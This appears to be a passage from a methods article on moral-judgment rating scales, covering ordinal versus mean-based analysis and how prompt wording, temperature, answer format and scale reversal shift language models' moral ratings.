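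The number of vignettes matters for the same reason. The business ethics scale of Kahane and colleagues averages six ratings with a correlation of .28 between them. If the ratings have equal variances, the variance of their average is (1 + 5 × .28)/6 = .40 of the variance of one rating. The standard deviation falls to 63%, so an effect of 0.11 standard deviations on each vignette becomes 0.17 on the average.

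When the same people judge both versions of a case, some researchers divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, and others divide it by the standard deviation of the individual changes in rating. With a mean difference of one point, a standard deviation of 2 in each condition and a correlation of .80 between the two ratings, the first calculation gives 0.50 and the second 0.79. A meta-analyst who mixes the two will find a difference between studies that comes only from the formula.

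### Linking two scales through shared acts

If two studies include some of the same acts, the ratings of those acts show how one scale corresponds to the other. For example, one study might use a seven-point scale and the other a slider from 0 to 100, but both might ask about stealing from a charity box, keeping extra change and taking a pen home from work.

| Act | Mean on 1–7 | Same mean rescaled to 0–100 | Mean on the slider |
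|---|---|---|---|
| Charity box | 1.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Extra change | 4.0 | 50 | 40 |
| Pen | 5.5 | 75 | 58 |
| Using the office printer for private letters | 5.0 | 67 | Not included |
| Reading a colleague's open email | Not included | – | 60 |

By linear rescaling, using the printer (67) is more acceptable than reading the email (60). But rescaling does badly on the shared acts, missing the slider mean for the pen by 17 points. A straight line fits all three of them exactly:

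slider rating = 12 × seven-point rating − 8

This puts the printer at 52, so it is now *less* acceptable than reading the email.

Real means will not fall exactly on a line. A line always fits two shared acts, so the researcher needs at least a third to check whether the relationship is linear. The acts should also cover the range of interest, because this example does not show how the two scales correspond above 5.5 on the first.

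Like King and colleagues' method, this one assumes that both groups judge the shared acts the same way. If the group using the slider is stricter about petty dishonesty, the line removes that difference from every comparison. The other acts on each study's list can also distort the link by changing how people rate the shared acts.

A small additional experiment lets researchers convert between scales without assuming that two different populations agree. They recruit one sample, randomly assign half the participants to each scale and have everyone rate the same acts. Any systematic difference between the halves then comes from the scales. The resulting conversion describes how that sample uses the scales, and another population might need a different one.

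### How averages can mislead

All the methods that use means are affected by a problem in the original studies, which treated ordered answers as evenly spaced numbers. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows that this can produce false alarms, miss real differences and reverse effects, and that averaging several items does not solve the problem.

An invented example can produce all three errors. Two towns rate an act on a five-point acceptability scale, and everyone has the same cut-points: 0, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8. The average judgment in Ashford is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Opinion in Brookfield is more divided, with a standard deviation of 2. For a standard deviation σ, the mean rating is

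mean = 1 + Σ [1 − Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ)]

because each cut-point that a judgment exceeds adds one point to the rating. The table gives Ashford's result and three possibilities for Brookfield.

| Town | Average judgment | Mean rating | Error in comparison with Ashford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | 0 | 2.04 | – |
| Brookfield | 0 | 2.41 | False alarm: equal judgments, different means |
| Brookfield | −0.30 | 2.21 | Reversal: harsher judgment, higher mean |
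| Brookfield | −0.56 | 2.04 | Miss: harsher judgment, equal means |

The errors arise because the scale gives different degrees of strong condemnation the same rating. Someone in Brookfield with a judgment of −4 gives a 1, as does someone with a judgment of −0.1, while the town's most accepting people can raise the mean with ratings of 4 and 5. None of these errors could occur if the spreads were equal.

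### Estimating the judgments instead

Ordinal regression fits the cut-point model to the number of people who chose each answer, instead of averaging the answers. The reversed case above shows how this method recovers the judgments. Each normal score in the table is the point below which the corresponding share of a standard normal distribution lies.

| Rating | Ashford: share at or below | Normal score | Brookfield: share at or below | Normal score |
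|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 56.0% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 65.5% | 0.40 | 63.7% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 1.00 | 74.2% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 1.80 | 85.3% | 1.05 |

With Ashford's average set at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, its normal scores are the cut-points. Each of Brookfield's normal scores equals 0.15 plus half of Ashford's corresponding score, so the four pairs of scores lie on a line. In the model, this line has a slope of 1/σ and an intercept of −μ/σ, where μ is Brookfield's average and σ is its standard deviation. Brookfield's standard deviation is therefore 2 and its average is −0.30. If the four points did not lie close to a line, either the towns would have different cut-points or the judgments would not be normally distributed.

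Unequal spreads also occur in real polls. In the stem-cell data from Bürkner and Vuorre, the same calculation gives religious liberals an average opinion 0.40 above that of moderates, with a spread about 1.2 times as large. The three points lie almost exactly on a line. Bürkner and Vuorre argue that researchers often have to fit an ordinal model to find out whether averages are safe to use, so they might as well use the model's results.

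Few researchers in some fields use the cut-point model. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) examined 94 papers with ordinal data from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction. They counted 257 tests comparing several groups or conditions, including 71 analyses of variance, which rely on means. They found only ten uses of cumulative link models, the family that contains the cut-point model.

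Rank-based tests are also common, but some still assume that the points on a scale are equally spaced. Syiem and Velloso note that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the most common test in their sample for comparing two ratings by the same person, subtracts one rating from the other before ranking, so it treats a change from 1 to 3 as equal to a change from 5 to 7. Other tests rank the answers directly and avoid this assumption, but they may miss real effects because they ignore how far apart the answers are.

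### What the ordinal model cannot fix

The model cannot detect when one group's cut-points have all shifted by the same amount. Its ranking of group averages also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of underlying judgments. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that when two groups have unequal variances, a lognormal transformation can reverse the ranking from such a model.

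Suppose we replace every judgment x in the two towns with eˣ and transform the cut-points in the same way. Everyone stays in the same order and gives the same answer, so we cannot tell from the ratings which version is right. The average of the transformed judgments is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is e^0.5 = 1.65 for Ashford and e^1.7 = 5.47 for Brookfield, where μ is −0.30. Brookfield is now more accepting on average, because the transformation gives great weight to its most accepting people.

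This also weakens the claim that the mean ratings reversed a "true" order. They reversed the order of the averages on a continuum where judgments are normally distributed, but underlying judgments have no natural unit that would make this continuum the right one. Comparing medians is safer. Ashford's median is 0 and Brookfield's is −0.30, and no transformation that preserves the order of people's judgments can make Brookfield's median the higher one.

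### The case for means

Researchers who defend using means reply that ratings can be useful without being perfectly evenly spaced. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the question is how close the spacing is to even, and whether treating it as even makes a practical difference. National rankings of happiness and moral acceptance both depend on the assumption of even spacing.

*How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* offers a test of whether any relabelling of the answers could reverse a result. For two groups, the difference in means is the sum, over all the steps of the scale, of

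size of the step × difference in the share of people above it

If one group has a larger share of people above each scale point except the highest, its mean is higher however the points are spaced. Ashford has a larger share above 1 than Brookfield (50% against 44%), but a smaller share above 2, 3 and 4. Assigning new numbers to the points can therefore give Ashford the higher mean, but if the other steps are equal, the step from 1 to 2 has to be almost four times as large as each of them. Readers can judge whether moving from "completely unacceptable" to the next point is that large a change of mind.

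The World Values Survey answers on homosexuality and euthanasia pass this test. At each of the nine steps between adjacent answers, a larger share of the 2017 American sample was above the step for homosexuality than for euthanasia. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points at the first step, but 10 points at the step from 5 to 6 and 24 at the last. Homosexuality would therefore have the higher mean in this sample whatever numbers we assigned to the answers, as long as they kept the answers in order.

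Relabelling the points on a happiness scale can reverse some published findings but not others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) lists many of these findings, with a "cost" that reflects how uneven the steps between points must be to change a result's sign. No relabelling can reverse the negative effect of unemployment on wellbeing in the first year, but the effect after five to six years can be reversed at a cost of 0.293. For widowhood after five to six years, the cost is only 0.081.

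The reply to Bond and Lang calls reversals based on an ordinal model "speculative" when no relabelling can reverse the means. In the stem-cell poll, for example, liberals had the larger share above each of the three steps, so a reversal would have to come from differences that the poll did not measure between people who gave the same answer, such as how strongly those who chose "definitely not fund" opposed funding.

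Mean moral ratings can be used to rank two groups or acts when one has a larger share of ratings above every cutoff on the scale. If the direction of the difference changes between cutoffs, the researcher should report this and fit an ordinal model that allows unequal spreads. Neither approach establishes that people in different studies meant the same thing by their answers.

### What a study has to report

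Researchers can make their ratings comparable with later work by publishing details that most articles have room for in an appendix:

- The full question and instructions in the language respondents read, every label with its number, and the order on the page. Gallup, for example, tells people to answer "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal", which a summary could easily omit.
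- The number of people who chose each answer for each act, including those who said "it depends", "not a moral issue" or nothing at all. If the researchers weight the sample, they should give both sets of figures.
- The complete list of acts and their order, or the method of randomising it.
- The rule behind any percentage, such as which answers count as "justifiable".
- The standard deviation for each act and condition, whether it describes single ratings or averages, and the correlation between conditions when the same people rated both.
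- Who the respondents were, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they answered an interviewer or a screen.

The counts of each answer matter most, because a reader can calculate almost every other summary from them. They would take little space even in a large study. The complete table for the 56 dilemmas of Pellegrini and colleagues, with eight possible answers each, would have 448 numbers.

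Researchers need more than counts to link a new scale to an old one. They can repeat several acts from the earlier study word for word, choosing ones that its respondents rated near the bottom, middle and top of the old scale.

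## How language models produce ratings and what changes them

To get a moral rating from a language model, a researcher writes a prompt containing the vignette, the question and a description of the scale, then reads the number in the reply. A model's answers vary for different reasons than people's do, although the method resembles a survey with one respondent. Rewording the prompt often changes the rating more than repeating the same prompt does.

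### From a prompt to a number

Huang used a typical prompt. After the story, Huang asked the model how morally acceptable one course of action was, defined 0 as "totally unacceptable" and 10 as "totally acceptable", and told it to reply with only a single integer.

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a short number. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it picks at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities.

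Suppose a model reads a vignette with a seven-point scale and gives a probability of .2 to the answer 4, .5 to 5 and .3 to 6. The researcher can turn this into a rating in three ways:

- A single answer at temperature 0 is always 5.
- Repeated answers at temperature 1 average about 5.1. With ten answers, the standard error of that average is 0.22.
- The average weighted by probability, 4 × .2 + 5 × .5 + 6 × .3, is exactly 5.1 and needs no sampling.

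Andersen and Dichas (2026) settled on the third method in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, where they gave a Norwegian version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six models. They had first asked for a number and searched the reply for it, but NorMistral, a Norwegian model, wrote prose, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated one digit. They then read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 at the place where the answer should begin, rescaled them to add up to 1 and used them as weights to average the digits. The results still depended on the prompt's wording. One of the NorMistral models favoured the digit 1 almost every time until they ended the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:".

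The weighted average requires access to the probabilities and a reply that begins with the rating. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities of the digits depend on that particular reasoning, so the researcher still has to sample several complete replies. Rescaling can also hide a high probability of refusal. If the opening words of a refusal have 90% of the probability and digits have 10%, the calculation still produces a precise-looking rating from the 10%.

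### Why repeated samples are not a population

The spread of a model's answers depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses, so a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to a hundred survey responses. In the example above, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.70 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become .11, .66 and .24, and the standard deviation falls to 0.57. At temperature 0 it is zero. An effect size that divides by this standard deviation would change with the temperature even if the model's ranking of the answers did not.

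Sampled answers also lack the correlations found between one person's answers to different questions. Among the 1,282 Norwegians in Andersen and Dichas's comparison sample, people who gave more weight to care also tended to give more weight to fairness (r = .61). The researchers put each question to the models in a fresh conversation, so an answer about care was unrelated to how the same simulated person would answer about fairness. When they tried to build respondents by sampling from these separate answers, the correlations between items fell towards zero.

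Statistical tests also go wrong when they treat repeated answers to the same statement as independent. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models rate their agreement with the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Four of the statements concern harming some people to benefit a larger number. Each model rated these four ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, giving 240 answers. The researchers used t-tests to compare the models' means with the mean of human respondents. Treating the 240 answers as independent overstates the evidence because they cover only four statements. Running every prompt 100 times would shrink the p-values further without adding any new statements.

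Huang made about 1.35 million calls but calculated uncertainty by resampling dilemmas, of which the main analysis has 18. Extra calls therefore make each dilemma's figure more precise but don't count as extra dilemmas. They added little precision because, even at temperature 1, 40% of the rating prompts that Huang repeated gave the same number every time. That share ranged from 9.5% to 78.5% across configurations.

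Researchers can get more varied ratings from a model by asking it to play many different people. The spread of the ratings then depends on the profiles the researchers invent, and they need ratings from real people to check whether the spread is realistic.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes give no rating. In Huang's data, the software flagged 4.3% of all trials as refusals, mostly on two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every rating prompt about these two, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered every one. Huang removed both dilemmas from the main analysis for all models, because one model's average over 20 dilemmas is hard to compare with another's over 18.

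Refusal also depends on settings unrelated to the moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of the 480 veterinary rating prompts in two configurations, but none in the same period with a manual reasoning budget switched on.

A flagged answer may still contain a moral view. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 121 flagged replies, and in 118 of them it discussed the dilemma but declined to rate it. Most of these concerned assisted suicide. The scale cannot record such replies, just as it cannot record a poll respondent's answer that something is "not a moral issue". Leaving them out of the average makes the remaining ratings look more complete than they are.

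Other answers are lost because the program that reads the replies can't interpret them. In one of Huang's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer with a plus or minus sign and usually put formatting characters around it. A strict program could read 12% of these answers, and one that ignored the formatting could read 97.5%. When researchers report only that a model "failed to respond", their software may have failed to read its answer.

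### One dilemma in many wordings

Huang tested how much a model's rating depends on the form of the question, using 20 dilemmas on subjects including sacrifice, redistribution and assisted dying. The ten models ran in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning Huang requested. Every call was a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

Each dilemma offers two courses. One causes harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Models rated both, in prompts that crossed four features:

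- the range of numbers (0 to 10, 0 to 100, −10 to +10 or −100 to +100)
- the moral word ("acceptable", "right" or "should")
- the anchor direction
- which of the two courses the question was about

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 prompts per dilemma. Huang's main measure uses the 24 with unsigned numbers. It converts every answer to a value a between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most acceptable, and then subtracts:

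θ = (mean a for the greater-good course) − (mean a for the rule-following course)

This difference, θ, is the model's stance on the dilemma and ranges from −1 to +1. If the sacrifice averages .7 and refusing averages .4, θ is .3, a moderate lean towards the sacrifice.

Each pair of prompts about the two courses gives one estimate of θ, so the 24 prompts yield twelve estimates per dilemma. Huang measured how much the twelve differ after removing random variation between repeats. The typical spread was between .10 and .21 depending on the configuration, with a median of .14. The dilemmas were much further apart, covering at least 1.35 of the 2 available units in every configuration, so changing the wording rarely turns a model's most favoured sacrifice into its least favoured.

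The wording can still decide the verdict on a close case. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini had a stance of −.16 on a dilemma set in Rwanda, but the spread between wordings was .40. An evaluator who used only one of the twelve wordings could easily have reported the opposite lean.

In the median configuration, differences between forms made up 90% of the variation among the twelve estimates, and noise between repeats made up 10%. Repeating the same form would therefore not have revealed the problem. The table shows where the differences between forms came from.

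| Feature of the prompt | Share of the variation between forms |
|---|---|
| Moral word | 44.6% |
| Moral word combined with anchor direction | 25.3% |
| Anchor direction | 19.9% |
| Range (0–10 or 0–100) | 2–3% |

Reversing the scale had a different effect for "acceptable" than for "right" or "should" (second row). The last row is consistent with the human evidence that adding points to a scale matters little beyond a certain length.

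An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore vary the wording rather than repeat one form. If the twelve forms were a random draw from all reasonable ones, averaging over them would reduce the median spread of .14 to a standard error of about .04. Repeating one form would leave the error near .14, no matter how many times it was run.

Huang treats all twelve forms as logically equivalent and calls the spread between them incoherence. This is too harsh when the forms use different moral words, because "should" sets a stricter standard than "acceptable". Some of the 44.6% probably comes from models correctly answering a different question.

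### What the stance cancels out

Subtracting one rating from another makes θ robust, but it discards information about how high the ratings were. Ratings of .9 and .8 give a stance of .1, and so do ratings of .2 and .1, even though the model rates both courses as acceptable in the first case and unacceptable in the second. Anyone studying how acceptable a model rates an act therefore needs the two ratings separately.

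The subtraction also limits what Huang's test of signed numbers can show. People tend to rate their own success higher on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. When Huang replaced the unsigned ranges with signed ones, the stance changed by at most .06 on average in any configuration, and the order of the dilemmas stayed the same. This is reassuring for comparisons between two courses of action, but the acceptability ratings themselves may have changed more. If signed numbers raised both ratings by .1, from .6 and .4 to .7 and .5, the stance would remain .2. For the same reason, a single acceptability rating may depend on the wording more than the figures of .10 to .21 suggest.

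### Reversing the scale

Language models can give certain numbers more often than others, regardless of what the numbers mean. The usual remedy is to ask each question twice, once with high numbers meaning approval and once with high numbers meaning disapproval, then reverse one of the ratings and average the two.

Let r be the rating a model would give on a scale from 1 to 7 if it had no bias towards higher numbers, and let h be the size of that bias. On the normal scale, the model answers r + h. On the reversed scale, r becomes 8 − r, so the model answers 8 − r + h, which converts back to r − h. The average of r + h and r − h is r, and half their difference is h. For example, if r = 3 and h = 0.5, the model answers 3.5 on the normal scale and 5.5 on the reversed scale. The 5.5 converts to 2.5, and the average of 3.5 and 2.5 is 3.

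Marraffini and colleagues built this correction into their benchmark. Their six versions of the instructions included numeric scales in both directions and word-only scales in both orders. The original questionnaire explains only the numbers 1, 4 and 7, but they listed all seven, on the grounds that models are sensitive to which options a prompt mentions.

The correction does not remove a model's tendency to answer near the middle of the scale. If a model answers 3 where it should answer 2, and 5 where it should answer 6, the reversed answer of 5 converts to 3 and the average is 3, one point too high. The correction can also make a model that ignores the labels look neutral. A model that always answers 7 has a converted average of (7 + 1)/2 = 4, "neither agree nor disagree".

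A large spread can reveal the second problem. On a seven-point scale, the standard deviation cannot exceed 3 (ignoring a small correction for sample size), and it reaches 3 when half the converted answers are 1 and half are 7. Falcon-7B's answers to the statements about harm had a mean of 3.89 and a standard deviation of 2.72. Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of their 30 results, including this one, because the answers varied too much. They chose the cutoff by looking at a histogram, so another team might have discarded different results.

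Andersen and Dichas had a more direct check, because their questionnaire includes two items with obvious answers, meant to catch inattentive people. A model passed if it put the first in the lower half of the scale and the second in the upper half. Qwen3-8B had a 99% probability of passing with the normal scale and 30% with the reversed one. It apparently followed the position of the digits rather than their meaning. Only Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed with both scales.

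Even for these two models, reversing the scale cut each one's squared distance from the average Norwegian profile roughly in half. Andersen and Dichas reported the midpoint of the profiles from the two scale directions. They claimed only that this midpoint no longer depended on direction, not that it was closer to the truth than either profile.

Reversing the scale can also confirm a surprising result. Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +.99 on Huang's Rwanda dilemma, while the other models mostly rejected the sacrifice. Gemini gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, so a misread scale cannot explain its answer.

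### Fewer approvals with yes and no

Evaluators often ask for a yes or no instead of a rating on a scale. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested whether this changes the result by giving five models 210 statements about values, for example that abortion should be legal. The models answered as survey respondents with specified ages, education and political views, either on a scale from 0 ("completely oppose") to 10 ("completely support") or by choosing one of two options.

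| Format | Share of answers in support |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10, counting ratings above 5 as support | 74.5% |
| Yes = support, no = oppose | 60.7% |
| 1 = support, 0 = oppose | 65.7% |
| 0 = support, 1 = oppose | 58.7% |

Support fell in all three two-option formats, so an aversion to the word "yes" cannot fully explain the drop. Lu and colleagues call it a negative bias. They also cite a study of households in Honduras in which people were more likely to say yes in a two-option format, the opposite of what the models did.

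The comparison depends on where the researchers cut the scale. They counted a 6 as support and assigned each 5 at random. A language model that uses 6 for "mostly sympathetic, with reservations" might answer no when it has to choose, without contradicting itself. In the cut-point model, the border between no and yes would then lie above the border between 5 and 6. The drop in support would show that the formats differ, but not which is wrong.

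A second experiment, in which the same models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative, had human ratings for comparison. The models called 24.6% of the headlines positive when the two options were neutral letters, compared with 39.9% when the researchers split the models' scale ratings at the midpoint. The two-option answers were more negative than the human ratings, while the scale ratings showed no clear bias. That favours the scale, at least for headlines. The models also tended to answer "no", and 59.3% of headlines counted as positive when "no" meant positive.

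### Saying no to both questions

The best-known fault of yes/no answers appears when a researcher reverses the question. Huang credits Cheung, Maier and Lieder with showing in 2025 that models often give the same answer when asked about a course of action and about its opposite, and do so much more often than people do.

Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the greater-good course when "yes" favours it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the share when "no" favours it ("Do you oppose?"). The bias is

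b = p₊ − p₋

A consistent respondent gives the same verdict both ways, so b is 0. One who always answers no has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so b is −1. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −.91, though Huang could read a complete set of Sonnet's answers in fewer than half of the cases.

Huang split this figure into two parts by also printing the options in the order "no or yes". For Sonnet 4.5, −.70 came from a preference for the word "no", and −.21 from a preference for whichever option came last. Haiku's bias came almost equally from the two preferences.

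Printed order can largely determine the result. In a follow-up, Huang gave three models the original question pairs from Cheung and colleagues. The table shows the share of pairs answered "no" both times minus the share answered "yes" both times.

| Model, with reasoning off | "Yes or no" | "No or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .94 | .22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .94 | .79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .32 | .33 |

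An evaluator who used only the first order would conclude that the two Claude models share the same fault, but swapping two words removes most of the fault in Haiku.

A model can consistently answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of a choice and when asked whether it opposes it, since a person who finds the choice tragic may do neither. Huang acknowledges this but gives reasons to think it explains little of the models' preference for "no". The models nearly always commit to one course when they answer in their own words, and the preference shrinks when arbitrary labels replace "yes" and "no".

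The bias is largest when a model has no firm view. Huang described this with a logistic curve, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ):

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here m is the strength of the pull towards "yes" (negative for "no"), and s measures how gradually answers change as the stance moves from one side to the other. For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, m is −.416 and s is .375. On a dilemma where its stance is 0, the formula gives 25% and 75%, a bias of −.50. When the stance is .8, it gives 74% and 96%, a bias of −.23. A test of easy moral questions can therefore make a susceptible model look consistent.

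Huang used the curve to predict Haiku's average bias on ten new dilemmas before looking at the answers. The predicted value was −.44 and the observed value was −.49, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor (r = .20).

### A bias that depends on the wording of the test

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning appeared almost free of bias in the approve/oppose test, with a score of −.08. Huang then had the models answer with a letter, where A sometimes meant yes and B no, and sometimes the reverse. Luna tended to choose the letter that meant yes, whether the question was "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?", a bias that had not shown up in the simpler test. Its score was +.42 after balancing the letters and their order.

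This finding, which is prominent in the paper's abstract, did not hold when the questions changed. In the original test, the two versions of a question differ by a single verb. Huang reran three configurations with pairs of fully rewritten questions about opposite actions, in the style of Cheung and colleagues. Luna's preference for affirming fell from +.42 to +.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and its preference for the word "no" grew from almost nothing (−.03) to −.29. The overall bias of the two Claude models grew, from −.74 to −.94 for Haiku and from −.91 to −.96 for Sonnet 4.5.

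All three models remained sensitive to the answer format, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on both the model and the question. A standard correction therefore won't work, such as adding 14 percentage points to every yes/no result because Lu and colleagues found a gap of that size. It is safer to ask in both directions and both orders and use p₊ + p₋ − 1, which largely cancels a constant bias towards one word. A model that always answers no then scores 0, so its answers aren't mistaken for condemnation.

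### Decisions in the model's own words

If the words "yes" and "no" cause the problem, an evaluator can leave them out. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, then had two other models, from different companies, classify each answer. In 97.5% of 23,035 replies, both classifiers judged that the reply committed to the same course of action. They disagreed only about whether a reply committed to any course at all.

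These decisions agreed well with the ratings. The correlation across dilemmas between θ and the free-text stance had a median of .87 over 21 configurations, and ranged from .77 for GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning to .94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. A perfect correlation was unlikely because ratings express degrees that are lost in a choice between two sides.

This correlation is the best evidence that a model's moral ratings reflect more than habits in choosing numbers. It supports the order of the dilemmas but not the exact ratings, since it would be just as high if every rating were .1 too favourable to the sacrifice. It also compares ratings of what is acceptable, right or obligatory with statements about what the model would do. People often distinguish between the two, and a model might do so on dilemmas outside this set.

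### Defining the scale inside the prompt

Scales for human respondents usually have a few words at each end, whereas a prompt for a language model can define every point. Researchers have written these definitions in ways that can affect the ratings.

For Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, a language model labelled 229 acts on a scale from −2 to +2. The instructions gave an example for every level:

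| Level | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|
| −2 | Poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer |
| −1 | Punching a friend during an argument |
| 0 | Drinking orange juice in the gym |
| +1 | Returning a lost wallet with the cash inside |
| +2 | Running into a burning building to save a stranger and suffering severe burns |

The prompt described these levels as absolute, so a minor breach of a social norm had to stay at −1 even if it was the worst act in the batch. This was meant to keep the model from stretching the scale to fit the list, as range-frequency theory says respondents do. But the prompt also asked the model to "rank" the acts from most blameworthy to most praiseworthy, which encourages comparison between them. To find out whether the word "absolute" prevents stretching, a researcher would have to put the same act in a mild batch and a severe one. The model's labels closely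 matched those of human annotators, but the annotators had worked with the same five levels, so the match mainly shows that people and the model could apply the same definitions.

The examples also affect the ratings. An act that falls between punching a friend and poisoning a dog has to be rated either −1 or −2, and using a murder as the −2 example instead would probably move some acts up to −1.

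Zhang and colleagues used these labels to select acts for their main test and to group the results. In that test, ten models chose the morally better of two people instead of using a scale. The researchers converted thousands of these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Scale labels and any tendency to produce certain numbers more often therefore could not affect the choices. But an Elo rating, like any ranking, only shows how an act compares with the others in the pool.

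### Telling the model what to notice

The 2026 study *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* shows how a prompt can suggest an answer. It took everyday situations, such as cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet, and made a positive and a negative version of each by adding a feeling ("Feeling relief, …" and "Feeling sadness, …").

On the seven-point scale, Qwen3-8B's ratings moved most, by an average of +1.21 points for positive feelings and −1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings moved by +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini 3 Flash's by −0.12 and −0.17.

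According to the main text, the models rated each situation independently. The appendix describes a prompt that presented all three versions together, told the models to consider how much acceptability changes when emotions are added, and asked for a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. A human participant given those instructions would guess the hypothesis at once. Even when a model is rating the versions independently within one prompt, it can see the other two, which it could not do in separate conversations.

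GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the same prompt and their ratings hardly changed, so the instructions did not force a result. The differences between models are therefore informative, though they may partly reflect how readily each model follows a hint. The size of the shifts is a poor predictor of how much ratings would change if a user mentioned a feeling in passing. Running the three versions in separate conversations would show how much of the effect came from the prompt.

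The top of the scale is also ambiguous, since the main text describes 7 as "entirely acceptable or praiseworthy" but the appendix labels it "completely acceptable".

### Reasoning, surrounding text and date

Letting a model reason before rating can change its rating considerably. On Huang's "Medicine" dilemma, GPT-5.4 mini's stance went from mild rejection of the greater-good course without reasoning (−.28) to +.13 with low reasoning effort and firm support with high effort (+.66). Claude Opus 5's stance shifted by only .06 on average between no reasoning and maximum reasoning, and its ratings became more consistent across wordings.

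A model may do little or no reasoning even when asked to. With the effort set to low, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99% of calls. In one configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens and typically used seven. A study that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" should report how much reasoning the model did, because the two conditions may be the same in practice.

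Text that the researcher did not write can also change a model's ratings. Huang first reached Gemini 3 Flash through a command-line program that adds its own material to each request. The resulting stances differed from those given to direct requests by .34 on average, more than twice the median spread between wordings, and the two sets correlated at only .70. Researchers can cause a similar shift deliberately by assigning a persona. Andersen and Dichas told models to answer as someone who cares most about either individuals or the group, and Gemma 4's scores differed between the two personas by 32.6 points out of a possible 60.

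A model's answers can also change over time. When Huang repeated identical forced-choice prompts after a few days or weeks, the answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Much of Luna's inconsistency is probably ordinary sampling noise, since its answers also varied more within a session. Researchers should still report the date and exact settings for ratings from a hosted model, as they report fieldwork dates for a human survey.

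The table lists the models behind the results in this section.

| Study | Models | How the researchers obtained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5; GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna; Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Four or five samples per rating prompt, temperature 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 | Choices between two people |
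| *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash | Ratings with a short explanation, temperature 0.2 |
| Andersen and Dichas | Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, NorMistral 11B and 7B | Average weighted by token probability |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Simulated respondents, temperature 0 |
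| Marraffini and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5, Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 7B and 40B, Yi 6B and 34B | Reasoning first, ten samples for each of six instructions, temperature 0.5 |

Huang queried the models from June to August 2026, and the oldest models in the table date from 2023. Newer models are not reliably steadier. In Huang's data, neither release date nor size predicted which biases a model had, and one of the most recent models had the largest preference for affirming. The emotion study, however, found smaller shifts in larger models. Evaluators who move to a new model have to repeat the checks with reversed scales and reworded questions, because a clean result for the previous model is weak evidence about the new one.

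## Comparing model ratings with human ratings

Evaluators usually judge a model's moral ratings by how closely they follow people's average ratings. The best-known comparison is *Can AI language models replace human participants?* by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rated 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated at .95 with the human averages.

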